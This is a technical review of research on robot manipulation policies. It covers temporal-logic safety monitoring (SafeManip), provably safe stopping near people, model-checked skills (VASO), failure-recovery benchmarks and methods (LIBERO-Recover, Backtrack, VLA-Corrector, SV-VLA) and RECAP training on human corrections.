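These rates measure the verifier's agreement with a critic, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how well a run is going, so they can't be compared directly with Guardian's, which look much worse. A chunk is labelled bad if the critic's estimate, lowered further for chunks shortly before a failure, falls below a cut-off. In a check on 120 complete runs, the verifier passed 84% of the chunks in successful runs and 52% of those in failed runs.

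In 10,000 simulated runs on each of LIBERO's four task suites, average success rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking one of several samples at random gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from the judging. But the policy was weak, and other VLAs exceed 90% on the same suites. On six tasks the policy already did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7% over 250 runs per task. Time per decision increased from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, mostly because of the extra sampling.

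Pre-VLA's "preemptive interception" doesn't stop the robot from taking a bad action when every sample is bad. After five rejections, the robot executes the rejected sample with the highest predicted advantage. EmbodiedSkills has the same limitation, since it always executes one of its five candidates. Gao and colleagues mention one selector, BOKBO, that can decline to act when all the candidates are poor. A real robot should stop or call a person in that situation.

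### The first EmbodiedSkills, and training on decision logs

The paper's first version, from September 2026, describes a different system under the same name. A VLM planner proposes one operation at a time, such as taking a new picture or executing part of a grasp. The runtime, which is ordinary software, checks whether the operation is allowed at that point and whether the necessary evidence is present and current. If the planner proposes an action based on an outdated picture, the runtime blocks it and records why. After each action chunk, a verifier decides whether to continue, move on, look again, replan, recover or finish.

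The planner can be trained on the resulting execution log. Each example contains what the planner could see at one decision, including earlier check results and errors, and the decision it should make. Wang and colleagues train the planner to generate only the decision, so pictures, tool results and messages from the environment serve only as input.

This separation matters because a language model learns to produce whatever text it is trained to predict. A typical log might contain the planner's request to check the grasp, followed by the runtime's reply that the gripper is holding the mug. If the planner were trained to predict both, it would learn that a confirmation usually follows such a request, and it might write the confirmation itself. The runtime must also not treat the planner's text as evidence, and in this design only the result of an operation can update the task record.

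Wrong check results can still affect what the planner learns, even when they are excluded from the training targets. If the verifier wrongly confirms a grasp, the planner learns to carry the mug to the sink in that situation. The log that Rui and colleagues kept in BEHAVIOR-1K would be risky training data because it contains far more recorded successes than a person could find in the videos.

The first version of the paper has no experiment comparing training with and without the separation. Its results mostly concern the policies and the loop around them. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots with 100 runs each, the full system succeeded 86.2% of the time. The success rate was 48.2% without checks between subtasks and 19.5% with only one action chunk per subtask.

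The 38-point drop exaggerates the benefit of checking. Another group's π0.5 policies scored 82.7% on the same tasks without this loop. The full system scored 3.5 points higher, and different training may account for some of that. The version without checks did so much worse because it moved to the next subtask on a fixed schedule, whether or not the last one was complete. Its policies had learned individual subtasks and relied on something else to determine when to switch.

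## SafeManip and stopping checks: rules that must hold throughout a run

A robot can put a cup on the right shelf but hit a vase with it on the way. Most simulated benchmarks would count this run as a success, because they test only whether the goal conditions hold, and the vase isn't part of the goal. A selector such as EmbodiedSkills, which picks the action with the best predicted chance of success, also fails to account for the collision.

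Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote safety rules that cover the whole run and tested robot policies against them in simulation.

### Rules about the order of events

The rules are in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for describing the order of events in a run that ends. Its basic terms are true or false at a single moment, such as "the gripper is touching raw food". The operators *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until* then relate one moment to others. If the breakfast robot also handled raw chicken, this rule would apply:

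always (contaminated → (no contact with clean things until sanitized))

Checking each moment separately couldn't enforce the rule, because touching a clean plate is fine before the robot handles the chicken but wrong afterwards.

Software compiles each rule into an automaton, which is always in one of a few states. A simple automaton for the rule against touching a plate after touching chicken has three states: clean, contaminated and violated. Touching the chicken moves it from "clean" to "contaminated", and then touching a plate moves it to "violated". If the robot touches the plate first, the automaton stays in "clean". It doesn't need to store the run, because its current state holds everything about the past that the rule depends on.

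Every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the monitor reads contacts, positions and joint angles from the simulator, works out which terms are true, and updates the automata. A second formula defines when a violation has ended, and the monitor then starts watching for the next one. This lets it count repeated violations and measure how long each lasted.

SafeManip has ten rule templates in eight categories:

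| Category | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Contact | avoid sustained contact with anything the task doesn't involve |
| Grasp | hold objects without slipping, and let go only on purpose |
| Release | leave each object at rest on a suitable support |
| Contamination | touch nothing clean after touching raw food |
| Starting a skill | begin only if the path is clear and the target is stable and ready |
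| Doors and drawers | back off if a moving door or drawer hits something |
| Transfers | get poured or tipped contents into the intended container |
| Enclosed spaces | reach in only when the door is fully open, and let go only when the object is inside |

Many of the templates would give wrong verdicts if applied literally. One requires a stable grasp until the robot releases the object. In this logic, "until" means the release must eventually happen, so a robot still correctly holding a mug when the run ends would break the rule. A mug that slips out and lands on the table could also pass as a release. Huang and colleagues use a weaker "until" that allows the run to end during a grasp, and they add a rule that a grasp must end with the gripper opening or with something already supporting the object. The software enforces 20 such detailed rules in all.

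The contact rule ignores any touch that lasts a second or less, so that brief grazes don't count as violations. It would catch a cup that scrapes along the vase for two seconds, but it could miss a quick knock that topples the vase.

### Violations in successful runs

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Five of them attempted 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365, and all seven attempted 40 tasks in LIBERO, with 50 runs per task. Each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its RoboCasa365 runs and in 3% to 27% of its LIBERO runs. The RoboCasa365 rate rose from 12% on the shortest tasks to 60% on the longest.

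Some of these runs succeeded. To compare them fairly with failed runs, Huang and colleagues counted violations per 100 occasions on which a rule applied, such as each time the robot let go of an object. The rate was between 0.7 and 4.1 in successful runs and 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed runs.

Violations add up even at the low rate seen in successful runs, because each run has many occasions when a rule applies. The contact rule alone applied 8 to 19 times in an average kitchen run. With 15 occasions per run and 2 violations per 100 occasions, successful runs would average 0.3 violations each. Fewer than 30% of successful runs would have a violation, because violations cluster in the same runs. Kitchen runs that broke the contact rule broke it three to four times on average.

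Training a policy to succeed more often didn't make it safer in this sense. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia policy, that differed only in their training data. The success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations stayed at about 5 per 100 occasions. The most successful version still broke a rule in 35.5% of its runs. Its grasps slipped less, but it spilled or misplaced more of what it transferred.

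To test the monitor, Huang and colleagues ran it on human demonstrations. In the kitchens, it found violations in 0.73% of the rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A person reviewed all 81 violations it reported in the kitchen and LIBERO demonstrations and agreed with every one. But the person reviewed only 19 checks that the monitor had passed, so the audit provides little evidence about what the monitor misses.

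Huang and colleagues attribute some contamination violations to the benchmark rather than the policy. Many kitchen scenes begin with raw food already touching boards and plates, and the simulator offers no way to sanitize the gripper, so even a policy that copies the demonstration exactly will break the contamination rule.

The totals also depend heavily on the evaluation setup. In the paper's first version, the best GR00T model broke a rule in 71.8% of runs, twice the later figure. Its success rate also differed between versions, so changes to the rules may not explain the whole difference.

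### Measuring how close a run came

SafeManip's automata report only whether a run broke a rule. Other systems calculate a *satisfaction margin*, which is positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if it broke it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of the table. The margin is 0.25 minus the distance at which it closes:

| Distance from the table | Margin | Verdict |
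|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | +0.20 | satisfied |
| 0.10 m | +0.15 | satisfied |
| 0.20 m | +0.05 | satisfied, but only just |
| 0.30 m | −0.05 | broken |

For a rule that must always hold, the margin of a run is the smallest margin at any moment in it. Suppose a cup must stay at least 5 centimetres from a vase, and its distance goes from 20 centimetres to 8 and then to 12. The margins at those moments are 15, 3 and 7 centimetres, so the run's margin is 3 centimetres.

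The system can also use the margin to warn before the robot breaks the rule. A model predicts the rest of the movement, and conformal prediction, which SAFE also uses to set its threshold, bounds the prediction error. If the predicted margin is 3 centimetres and the error could be 5, the cup might come 2 centimetres too close, so the system raises an alarm. As with SAFE, the bound holds only for runs from the same pool as the calibration runs.

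### Stopping before a person arrives

Some violations are too serious to tolerate even once. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a check between a learned policy and a simulated six-jointed arm working beside a person. The arm may move only if it could still stop completely before the person could enter its range.

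The policy chooses a new target posture every 200 milliseconds, which is too slow for reacting to a hand that suddenly reaches in. The check therefore runs every 4 milliseconds. One cycle works like this:

1. The arm carries out a 4-millisecond step that passed the previous check. That check also approved a braking movement that can begin when the step ends.
2. Meanwhile, the software plans the next step towards the policy's target, followed by a new braking movement that ends in a full stop.
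3. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through during the step and the braking, and all the space the person could reach in that time. It represents both with capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), which makes it quick to test whether they overlap.
4. If they don't overlap, the arm takes the new step. If they do, it begins the braking movement that the previous check approved. The checks continue as the arm slows, and it resumes once a new movement passes.

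Under the published settings, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second, with braking limited to 10 radians per second squared, needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop. A person's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, so an arm at top speed must start braking while the hand is still at least that far from the space the arm will sweep through. A slower arm can start braking when the hand is closer.

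The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It takes a step only if the software has verified both the step and a way to stop afterwards. If the next check fails, the arm can still use the stop verified in the previous check. The arm therefore always has a safe way to stop, however long it runs and whatever the policy proposes, so nobody has to inspect the neural network.

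The proof doesn't rule out contact, since a person can still walk into the stopped arm. It also rests on several assumptions:

- No part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an international standard on the placement of machine safeguards.
- Sensors, such as a motion-capture system, locate all of the person's joints within a known margin of error.
- The arm follows its planned movement exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to an existing extension that allows for deviations.

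### The effect on learning

Thumm and Althoff trained the policy by trial and error, with and without the check. When the task was to reach random targets, the arm collided dangerously in about 20% of attempts without the check and in none with it. Both policies ended up reaching the target about 65% of the time, although the unchecked one learned slightly faster.

In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unchecked policy hit the person in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about 25% of attempts after that, and it never learned to reach the target. The checked policy learned to go around the person. Wan and colleagues say it improved because dangerous collisions no longer cut attempts short.

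The person's movements came from a single recording of somebody walking to a table and using a wrench, with small changes in position and timing. The proof doesn't depend on this recording, but the learning results might.

### Returning a counterexample to the skill's author

Software can also check a robot's program before the robot runs it. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills written by a language model, GPT-5-nano. Each skill includes a plan template and functions that connect logical terms such as "person observed" to the robot's sensors and commands. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, uses the skill to write a plan for a particular task.

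VASO translates the plan into an automaton and passes it to a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of states for one that breaks a rule, called a counterexample. For example, a plan might let a wheeled robot continue forward after its camera has detected a person, which breaks the rule that the robot must stop at the next step. VASO turns the counterexample into a short text that names the broken rule and returns it to GPT-5-nano, which rewrites the skill. The correction carries over to later plans that use the skill, and neither model needs retraining.

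Yang and colleagues tested VASO with 11 rules on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter. They measured safety as the average share of rules that a plan satisfies. The revised skills reached 97.2%, although the paper reports 95% or 96.6% in some comparisons. A method that used the same kind of feedback to edit an ordinary prompt, with no skill structure, levelled off near 85%. Because the score is an average over rules, the share of plans that broke at least one rule may be higher than 2.8%.

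VASO's guarantee is weaker than Thumm and Althoff's because nobody verified the functions GPT-5-nano wrote. If the function for "person observed" returns false when somebody is half hidden behind a door, a plan can satisfy every rule while the robot keeps driving. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can invalidate the guarantee. The rule about people also requires only a stop command at the next step and doesn't cover how far the robot rolls before it stops.

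### What the proofs leave out

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only what somebody has modelled and what the sensors detect. Thumm and Althoff's calculation leaves out anyone the sensors miss. It also covers the arm's links but not objects the gripper holds, so a knife would have to be added. SafeManip's monitor relies on the simulator's exact positions and contacts, which a real robot could only estimate.

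A guarantee proved in a theorem can also fail to carry over to the software. Wan and colleagues describe a safety filter that overrides any action that would take the robot out of a safe region. The theorem holds for an exact mathematical function, but in their experiments they approximated it with a neural network and skipped the step that would have verified the approximation.

Even so, a proof like Thumm and Althoff's greatly reduces what has to be trusted. It relies on the arm's braking distance and the sensor's error, which engineers can measure, and on an assumed human speed, which they can raise if 2 metres per second seems too low. They have no comparable way to measure whether a policy will behave well in every kitchen.

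The other common objection is that a robot that always stops safely may never finish its task. In the experiment with random targets, about 25% of the checked attempts ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. Each attempt was limited to 20 seconds, so the robot would have completed some of these with more time. The arm also stops for many movements the person doesn't make, because the software must allow for every movement the person could make.

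Instructions to be careful can have a similar effect. In the first version of SafeManip, Huang and colleagues told the best GR00T model to put safety before success. Its success rate fell from 43.9% to 26.4%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A longer prompt that listed the safety rules reduced success to 6.9% but violations only to 65.1%.

Stopping isn't always safe. An arm bolted to a table can hold still indefinitely, but a two-legged robot that stops in mid-stride may fall over, and a robot that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. These robots need a different safe state, and somebody has to work out how to reach it from every point in the task.

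### Safety standards and machinery law

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions, such as a protective stop, to reach a specified level of reliability. Thumm and Althoff based their check on a 2021 draft of the standard, which includes "speed and separation monitoring", a method of keeping a moving robot away from people. The 2025 edition keeps this method. That edition has no separate requirements for neural networks, so a manufacturer that uses one in a safety function has to show that the function is as reliable as any other.

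The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, directly addresses machine learning. An independent body must assess any component that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement. They must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year, and allow the machine to be corrected at any time. It's debatable whether a network that stops learning before it is sold counts as self-evolving.

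These requirements favour designs like Thumm and Althoff's, in which a learned policy proposes movements and conventional software allows or blocks them. The policy then performs no safety function. But if the check uses a neural network to find people in camera images, that network becomes part of the safety function, and a missed detection matters as much as a faulty brake. Some factories avoid the problem by putting barriers around their humanoid robots, which isn't practical in a home kitchen.

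## LIBERO-Recover: what a policy can do after it has failed

A safe stop prevents further damage but doesn't get the mug into the sink. What the robot can do next depends on how the failed attempt left the scene. Most benchmarks don't test this because they start every run from a tidy scene. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,178 situations in which a policy has already failed, and the robot has to complete the original task from that point.

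To collect the situations, Liu and colleagues ran several policies on the 130 simulated tasks of LIBERO and let them fail without interference. A VLM marked the moment in each video when the run went wrong, and the simulator supplied the exact positions of the robot and the objects. The VLM also sorted the failures into four levels, and four experienced robot operators reviewed its labels.

| Level | What the robot must do | Example |
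|---|---|---|
| 1. Action retry | repeat the same action | the gripper missed, but the object hasn't moved |
| 2. Action adaptation | change the grip or the approach | a moka pot lies on its side, so the usual grip no longer fits |
| 3. Object state recovery | restore the object before continuing | a failed grasp has pushed a bowl out of place |
| 4. Environmental recovery | clear or restore something else first | a bowl now blocks the way to a wine bottle |

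The reviewers also judged whether each repair was physically possible. People demonstrated recoveries in 413 situations, but the team kept those situations out of the test, so a few of the hardest test situations may have no solution.

### Success by level

Liu and colleagues tested four VLAs and two policies built on video-generating models, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy. They trained all six in one software framework, so these versions differ from the released models. They ran ten trials of each situation, with the objects shifted by up to two centimetres. The table averages the results over LIBERO's four task suites.

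| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

On ordinary LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time and GR00T N1.5 86.5%. Across all the failure situations, they averaged 23.0% and 17.8%. (The paper's text gives 20.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, but its table averages to 23.0%.) A policy that does better than another on ordinary tasks can also do worse at recovery. On the largest suite, Wan2-Policy was 14.4 points ahead of GR00T N1.5 on ordinary tasks but 5 points behind it after a failure.

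The best policy succeeded in only 48% of level 1 trials, which is surprisingly low because the scene has hardly changed at that level and a second attempt should work about as often as a first. One likely reason is that the arm has moved and may be in a pose from which no demonstration started. Half of the trials also began with the gripper fully closed, which is rare at the start of an ordinary run. The benchmark also includes only situations in which some policy had already failed, which partly explains the low scores.

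Scores clearly fall from level to level on average, but not on every suite. On the spatial relations suite, for example, π0 scored 11.2% at level 2 and 13.7% at level 3. Seven of the 16 results for π0 are identical to those for OpenVLA-OFT, including all four on the largest suite, so the published table may contain copying errors.

### When a retry makes things worse

From level 2 up, a robot can't recover by simply repeating its original motion. Two policies trained on human demonstrations of recovery still did this. In a level 2 run, a moka pot had fallen onto its side, and the policy kept reaching for it as if it were upright. After several attempts, the gripper was further from a workable grip than at the start. In a level 4 run, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot should have moved the bowl aside, but it repeated the original reach, hit the bowl again and pushed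 the objects into a worse arrangement.

In other runs the policy didn't retry. One robot missed a black bowl and moved its empty gripper to the plate. Internal alarms tend to miss this kind of failure, in which the robot continues without any sign of trouble.

Liu and colleagues also compared how often policies succeeded when restarted from states before and after a failure. In one example, they saved the simulator's state every 20 steps of a failed GR00T N1.5 run and restarted the policy from each one. It completed the task from the two states saved before the failure and from none of the later ones. Across the policies, average success was between 15% and 38% from states before the failure, depending on the suite, and between 0.3% and 7% from states after it. Even the success rates from before the failure are far below the ordinary scores, so a run may already be in trouble before anything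 visibly goes wrong, and a system that goes back only a moment may not go back far enough.

### Six responses and their preconditions

A recovery is itself a behaviour with a precondition. The table lists six responses, roughly from mild to drastic.

| Response | What the system does | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | runs the same skill again | the object is still where the skill can handle it, and the failure was partly bad luck |
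| Retry from a changed pose | moves the arm or the base, then runs the skill again | the robot's position contributed to the failure, and it has room to move |
| Return to an earlier state | retraces the arm's path, then continues | the earlier pose was a good one, and the way back is still clear |
| Replan | chooses different steps, such as standing the mug up first | the system knows what has changed and has a skill for every new step |
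| Hand over | calls a person | somebody is available, and the robot can wait safely |
| Stop | ends the task | the robot can reach a safe state from where it is |

A plain retry suits level 1. Starting from a different pose gives even a deterministic policy a new view, so it may act differently. The BEHAVIOR-1K robot changed its pose by driving up to the object again. Levels 3 and 4 need a new plan, because changing the arm's pose will not stand a toppled mug upright.

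Replanning fails if none of the robot's skills can carry out the new step. *Recova* (2026) supplies the missing skills as programs, which take over when the policy runs out of time or, in some tests, stops making progress. On LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with altered tasks and scenes, the policy and programs together succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, 7.1 percentage points more than the best competing method, though they did worse than that method on the suite that varies the objects. The tests placed objects in positions that the programs' developers hadn't used, but recovery still requires a program developed for the kind of failure that occurs.

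A person can handle failures that nobody has programmed for. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* (2026) used expert intervention to estimate how much an ideal feedback loop could improve success. Success rose by 13% in LIBERO and by 35% on real robots. The study treats these gains as an upper bound for automatic systems, and a home robot would have to interrupt somebody to get them. People also need a way to step in when the robot hasn't asked for help. *FLARE* (2026), which trains policies to recover by themselves, recommends an emergency override for the operator and fixed safety limits on every recovery movement.

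### Retracing the arm's path

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested the third response. Its system, Backtrack, uses a small detector much like SAFE. When the detector raises an alarm, a controller pauses the policy, replays the arm's recent movements in reverse, and returns control to the unchanged policy.

Backtrack reverses the movements the arm actually made rather than the ones the policy commanded. If the gripper was pressing against the table, the arm moved less than commanded, so reversing the command would take it too far. Backtrack also reverses the gripper's commands, so going back past a grasp releases the object. It doesn't restore objects the robot knocked over.

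The main test was LIBERO's suite of long tasks, with 2,500 simulated runs for each policy. Backtrack raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA (a small VLA), from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Extra time can't explain these gains, because every run, with or without Backtrack, had twice the usual time limit, and time spent retreating counted toward the limit. Doubling the limit alone had added only 2.3 to 3.7 points, so most failing policies don't recover when given more time.

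SmolVLA failed in 39% of its unassisted runs. Backtrack, which retries the same policy from an earlier pose, removed about a fifth of those failures. Landeg and Tambe expect that recovering from many of the rest will require a different strategy.

### VLA-Corrector: changing the instruction

Another way to get different behaviour from an unchanged policy is to give it different words. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, do this with π0.5. (Another 2026 system has the same name but is unrelated to this one.)

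A small network takes in recent images from two cameras, the robot's own position readings and the actions it has executed. It outputs the risk that the run is failing and the current stage of the task (approaching, aligning, grasping, moving or placing). It learned to produce these outputs from a rule-based program that could read the exact positions of objects in the simulator. The network doesn't need those positions, so it could also run on a real robot.

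If the risk exceeds 0.40 four times in a row, the system discards the rest of the current action chunk. It keeps the original instruction and adds "Immediate recovery:" followed by an instruction for the current stage. If the network's stage estimate is uncertain, the added text is generic. π0.5 then follows the longer instruction for up to 100 actions before the system restores the original.

Song and colleagues tested the system in 1,000 simulated runs per condition. They added random errors to the robot's actions, moved the target object by ten centimetres, moved the goal area by the same distance, or did all three.

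| Condition | π0.5 alone | With the learned verifier | With the rule-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Errors in the actions | 85.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Target object moved | 78.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Goal area moved | 77.6% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| All three | 70.9% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 70.9% to 80.2% on "standard LIBERO", comes from the last row. Without disturbances, the gain was 0.4 points. On two difficulty levels of *LIBERO-Plus*, a harder version of the benchmark that also varies conditions such as lighting and camera position, success rose from 73.7% to 79.0% and from 66.7% to 72.6%.

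The learned verifier comes close to the rule-based one, so exact positions add little here. It's less clear that the added words cause the improvement, because π0.5 also gets a new observation after every three actions during recovery instead of every five. The recovery actions also seem to come on top of the normal limit of 280 steps, which would give the assisted runs more time. A fair comparison would give the same extra steps and more frequent observations to a policy that keeps its original instruction, but the published results don't include this condition.

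Song and colleagues tested the system on a real robot, moving the target object after the robot had started. The three tasks were opening a toy drawer, placing a block in a compartment and pouring water, with 40 trials each. The robot succeeded in 99 of 120 trials (82.5%) without the system and 106 (88.3%) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### SV-VLA: checking a long plan against the camera

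Recovery also depends on how many actions the robot executes before it observes the scene again. In LIBERO-Recover, success fell as this number rose from 4 to 32. Observing often is slow, though, because a large VLA can take more than a second to produce a plan.

*Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SV-VLA, a system meant to avoid most of that overhead. OpenVLA-OFT plans 64 actions at once. As the robot carries them out, a small network receives the latest camera image and a summary of the situation when the plan was made, and predicts the action the robot should take at that moment. If this differs from the planned action by more than a threshold, the system discards the rest of the plan and calls OpenVLA-OFT again.

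Averaged over three LIBERO suites, plans of 64 actions with no checks succeeded 79.5% of the time and took 5.7 seconds of computation per run. SV-VLA succeeded 90.9% of the time and took 8.8 seconds. Unchecked plans of eight actions had the highest success rate, 96.0%, but took 15.9 seconds. Checking therefore recovered much of the success lost by using long plans, but replanning more often worked better when there was time for it.

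The time saving is somewhat doubtful. A run has 14.5 plans of eight actions each, or about 116 actions. Checking before almost every action would require about a hundred checks, but the paper reports 13.3 per run. At the reported 0.081 seconds each, a hundred checks would take about eight seconds and cancel the saving. Either the small network runs less often than the description suggests, or the count covers something else.

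Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system on one suite, LIBERO-Spatial:

| Version | Success | Actions per plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of 8 actions, no checks | 93.0% | 8 |
| Plans of 64 actions, no checks | 68.0% | 64 |
| Full SV-VLA | 83.0% | 37 |
| Checks without the summary of the original situation | 73.7% | 25 |
| Checks without the current camera image | 63.7% | 13 |
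| No replanning | 15.5% | 64 |

The 15.5% in the last row measures how well the small network can do the task alone, so it doesn't show that checking without recovery is far worse than no checking. Removing the replanning also changed which network controlled the robot. The system called OpenVLA-OFT once, at the start, and from then on the robot executed the small network's own predictions. If the system had raised alarms but kept following the original plan, the robot would have made the same movements as in the unchecked version, and success would have stayed at 68.0%.

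The version without the current image is better evidence about recovery. It interrupted its plans most often, after 13 actions on average, and still did slightly worse than the version that never checked, so replanning at poorly chosen moments can cancel its benefit.

### False alarms, time and limits

Recovery helps only if it rescues more runs than it spoils, as in the breakfast arithmetic. Landeg and Tambe show how much this balance depends on the policy and the task. On LIBERO's suite of object tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, which is 124 successes for every failure. Spoiling 1% of the good runs would lose more successes than rescuing every failed run would add. SmolVLA has only 1.6 successes per failure on the long tasks, so recovery can still help it with many more false alarms.

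The threshold matters for the same reason. Landeg and Tambe ran their detector on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, of which 135 had failed. With the threshold at 0.99, it caught 80% of the failures (about 108) and raised false alarms in 2.0% of the good runs (about 53). At 0.90, it caught 96% of the failures (about 130), but the false alarm rate rose to 6.1% (about 161 runs), so false alarms outnumbered correct ones.

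A false alarm does less damage if the response is brief. On the long tasks, with the threshold at 0.90, retreats of 50 steps still raised π0.5's success rate from 94.7% without recovery to 95.6%, but retreats of up to 150 steps lowered it to 92.8%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the long retreats used up the time the robot needed to finish, although their experiment doesn't rule out other causes. In *VLA-Corrector*, about a fifth of the interventions were unnecessary, but the success rate in runs without disturbances didn't fall. A false alarm there doesn't move the arm or change the instruction, so the robot can often carry on.

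Without a limit on retreats, a robot that can't complete part of a task will keep retrying it until somebody intervenes. Backtrack allows three retreats per run and ignores new alarms for a set number of steps after each, so that the detector doesn't react again to the state the arm has just left. When Landeg and Tambe varied the maximum from one to five for π0.5, success changed by at most 0.6 points, and no setting was clearly best. A low limit therefore had little effect on success in that test, and it guarantees that the loop ends.

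The arithmetic from the breakfast example suggests why later retries add so little. Suppose a skill fails 10% of the time, and that half of those failures are bad luck and half are situations the policy can never handle. One retry fixes 90% of the unlucky cases. Of the runs that have now failed twice, 91% are ones the policy can never handle, so a third identical attempt succeeds only about 8% of the time. After two failures, the robot should change its approach or call a person for help. Ten tries, the limit in *Robot Utility Models*, make sense only if each try takes little time and effort and leaves the scene as it was.

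### Training on demonstrated recoveries

A policy could also learn to recover without an outside controller. Liu and colleagues had four people remotely control the simulated robot to finish the tasks from the 413 situations they had set aside. They then retrained two policies on the resulting 3,184 recoveries mixed with the ordinary demonstrations. Success after a failure rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

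They also gave the policies pictures from earlier in the run to compare with the current scene. The paper credits these pictures with raising success to 18.9% and 26.8%. But according to its appendix, these policies had also been trained on the recoveries. Compared with training on the recoveries alone, adding the pictures lowered GR00T N1.5's score by 2.3 points and raised OpenVLA-OFT's by 1.4, so there is little evidence that the pictures help.

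Training on recoveries barely changed success rates on ordinary LIBERO tasks. GR00T N1.5 went from 86.5% to 87.2% and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 96.6%. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve, but GR00T N1.5 still failed more than one run in eight. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy must also recognise a failure as it develops during its own run. A policy can't learn this from their demonstrations, because each one begins after the failure has happened. A person who corrects a running policy, by contrast, steps in while the mistake is developing.

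## RECAP: training a policy on its own runs and on human corrections

When a person takes over from a running robot, the recording shows both the policy's mistake and how to recover from it. RECAP, a training method from Physical Intelligence, uses these recordings along with runs in which nobody stepped in. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward). Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *π*0.6* and apply it to a VLA that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes.

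Physical Intelligence's web post about RECAP, *π*0.6* (2025), points out that a policy trained to copy its earlier runs would learn to repeat its mistakes. Discarding the failed runs could waste useful data, since most of a failed run may be good. RECAP keeps them and labels each action as better or worse than expected.

### Demonstrations, solo runs and takeovers

The VLA first trains on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. It then trains on demonstrations of one target task, such as making espresso, and attempts that task on real robots. In some attempts it works alone, while in others an expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong. People record whether each attempt succeeded.

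Human takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes but do less for speed and fine detail, because stepping in disrupts the run and even experts do it inconsistently. The robot's solo runs help more with speed and fine detail, since some of its successful attempts are faster than others.

A second network, the value function, trains on all the data collected for the task. RECAP uses this network's estimates to label the actions, and the VLA then trains on the labelled data. The cycle can repeat. Each round starts from the general pretrained model rather than the previous round's version, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift.

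### The value function and the label

The value function estimates how far the robot is from finishing. Each step subtracts one point, a success ends the run with no further deduction, and a failure subtracts a large penalty. In a successful run, the correct value at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left. If similar situations sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure, the estimate falls between the values for those two outcomes, so a low value can mean either that many steps remain or that failure is likely.

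The *advantage* of an action compares what happened next with what the value function predicted:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

In the task-specific rounds, N is 50 steps, about one second on these robots. If the robot gets one second closer to finishing during that time, the time spent and the progress cancel, and the advantage is zero.

This calculation can also trace a failure to the earlier mistake that caused it. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot grips a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle and later struggles to lock it into the espresso machine as a result. The estimate from a value function trained on enough such runs should drop as soon as the robot takes the bad grip. This works only if the camera images show the difference between a good grip and a bad one.

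RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label, using a threshold for each task. Usually about 40% of the data from the robot's runs is labeled positive. For folding T-shirts, where the demonstrated method was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues lowered the share to about 10%. The VLA receives the label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces the actions. When the finished policy is deployed, the text is normally fixed at "Advantage: positive".

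### One missed grasp, labelled

Suppose the breakfast robot misses the mug and a person steps in. The values below are invented and measured in seconds, and the threshold is 0.2.

| Second | What happens | Value before and after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy moves towards the mug | −10, −9 | 0 | negative |
| 2 | The gripper closes beside the handle and pushes the mug away | −9, −16 | −8 | negative |
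| 3 | The policy lifts the empty gripper | −16, −18 | −3 | negative |
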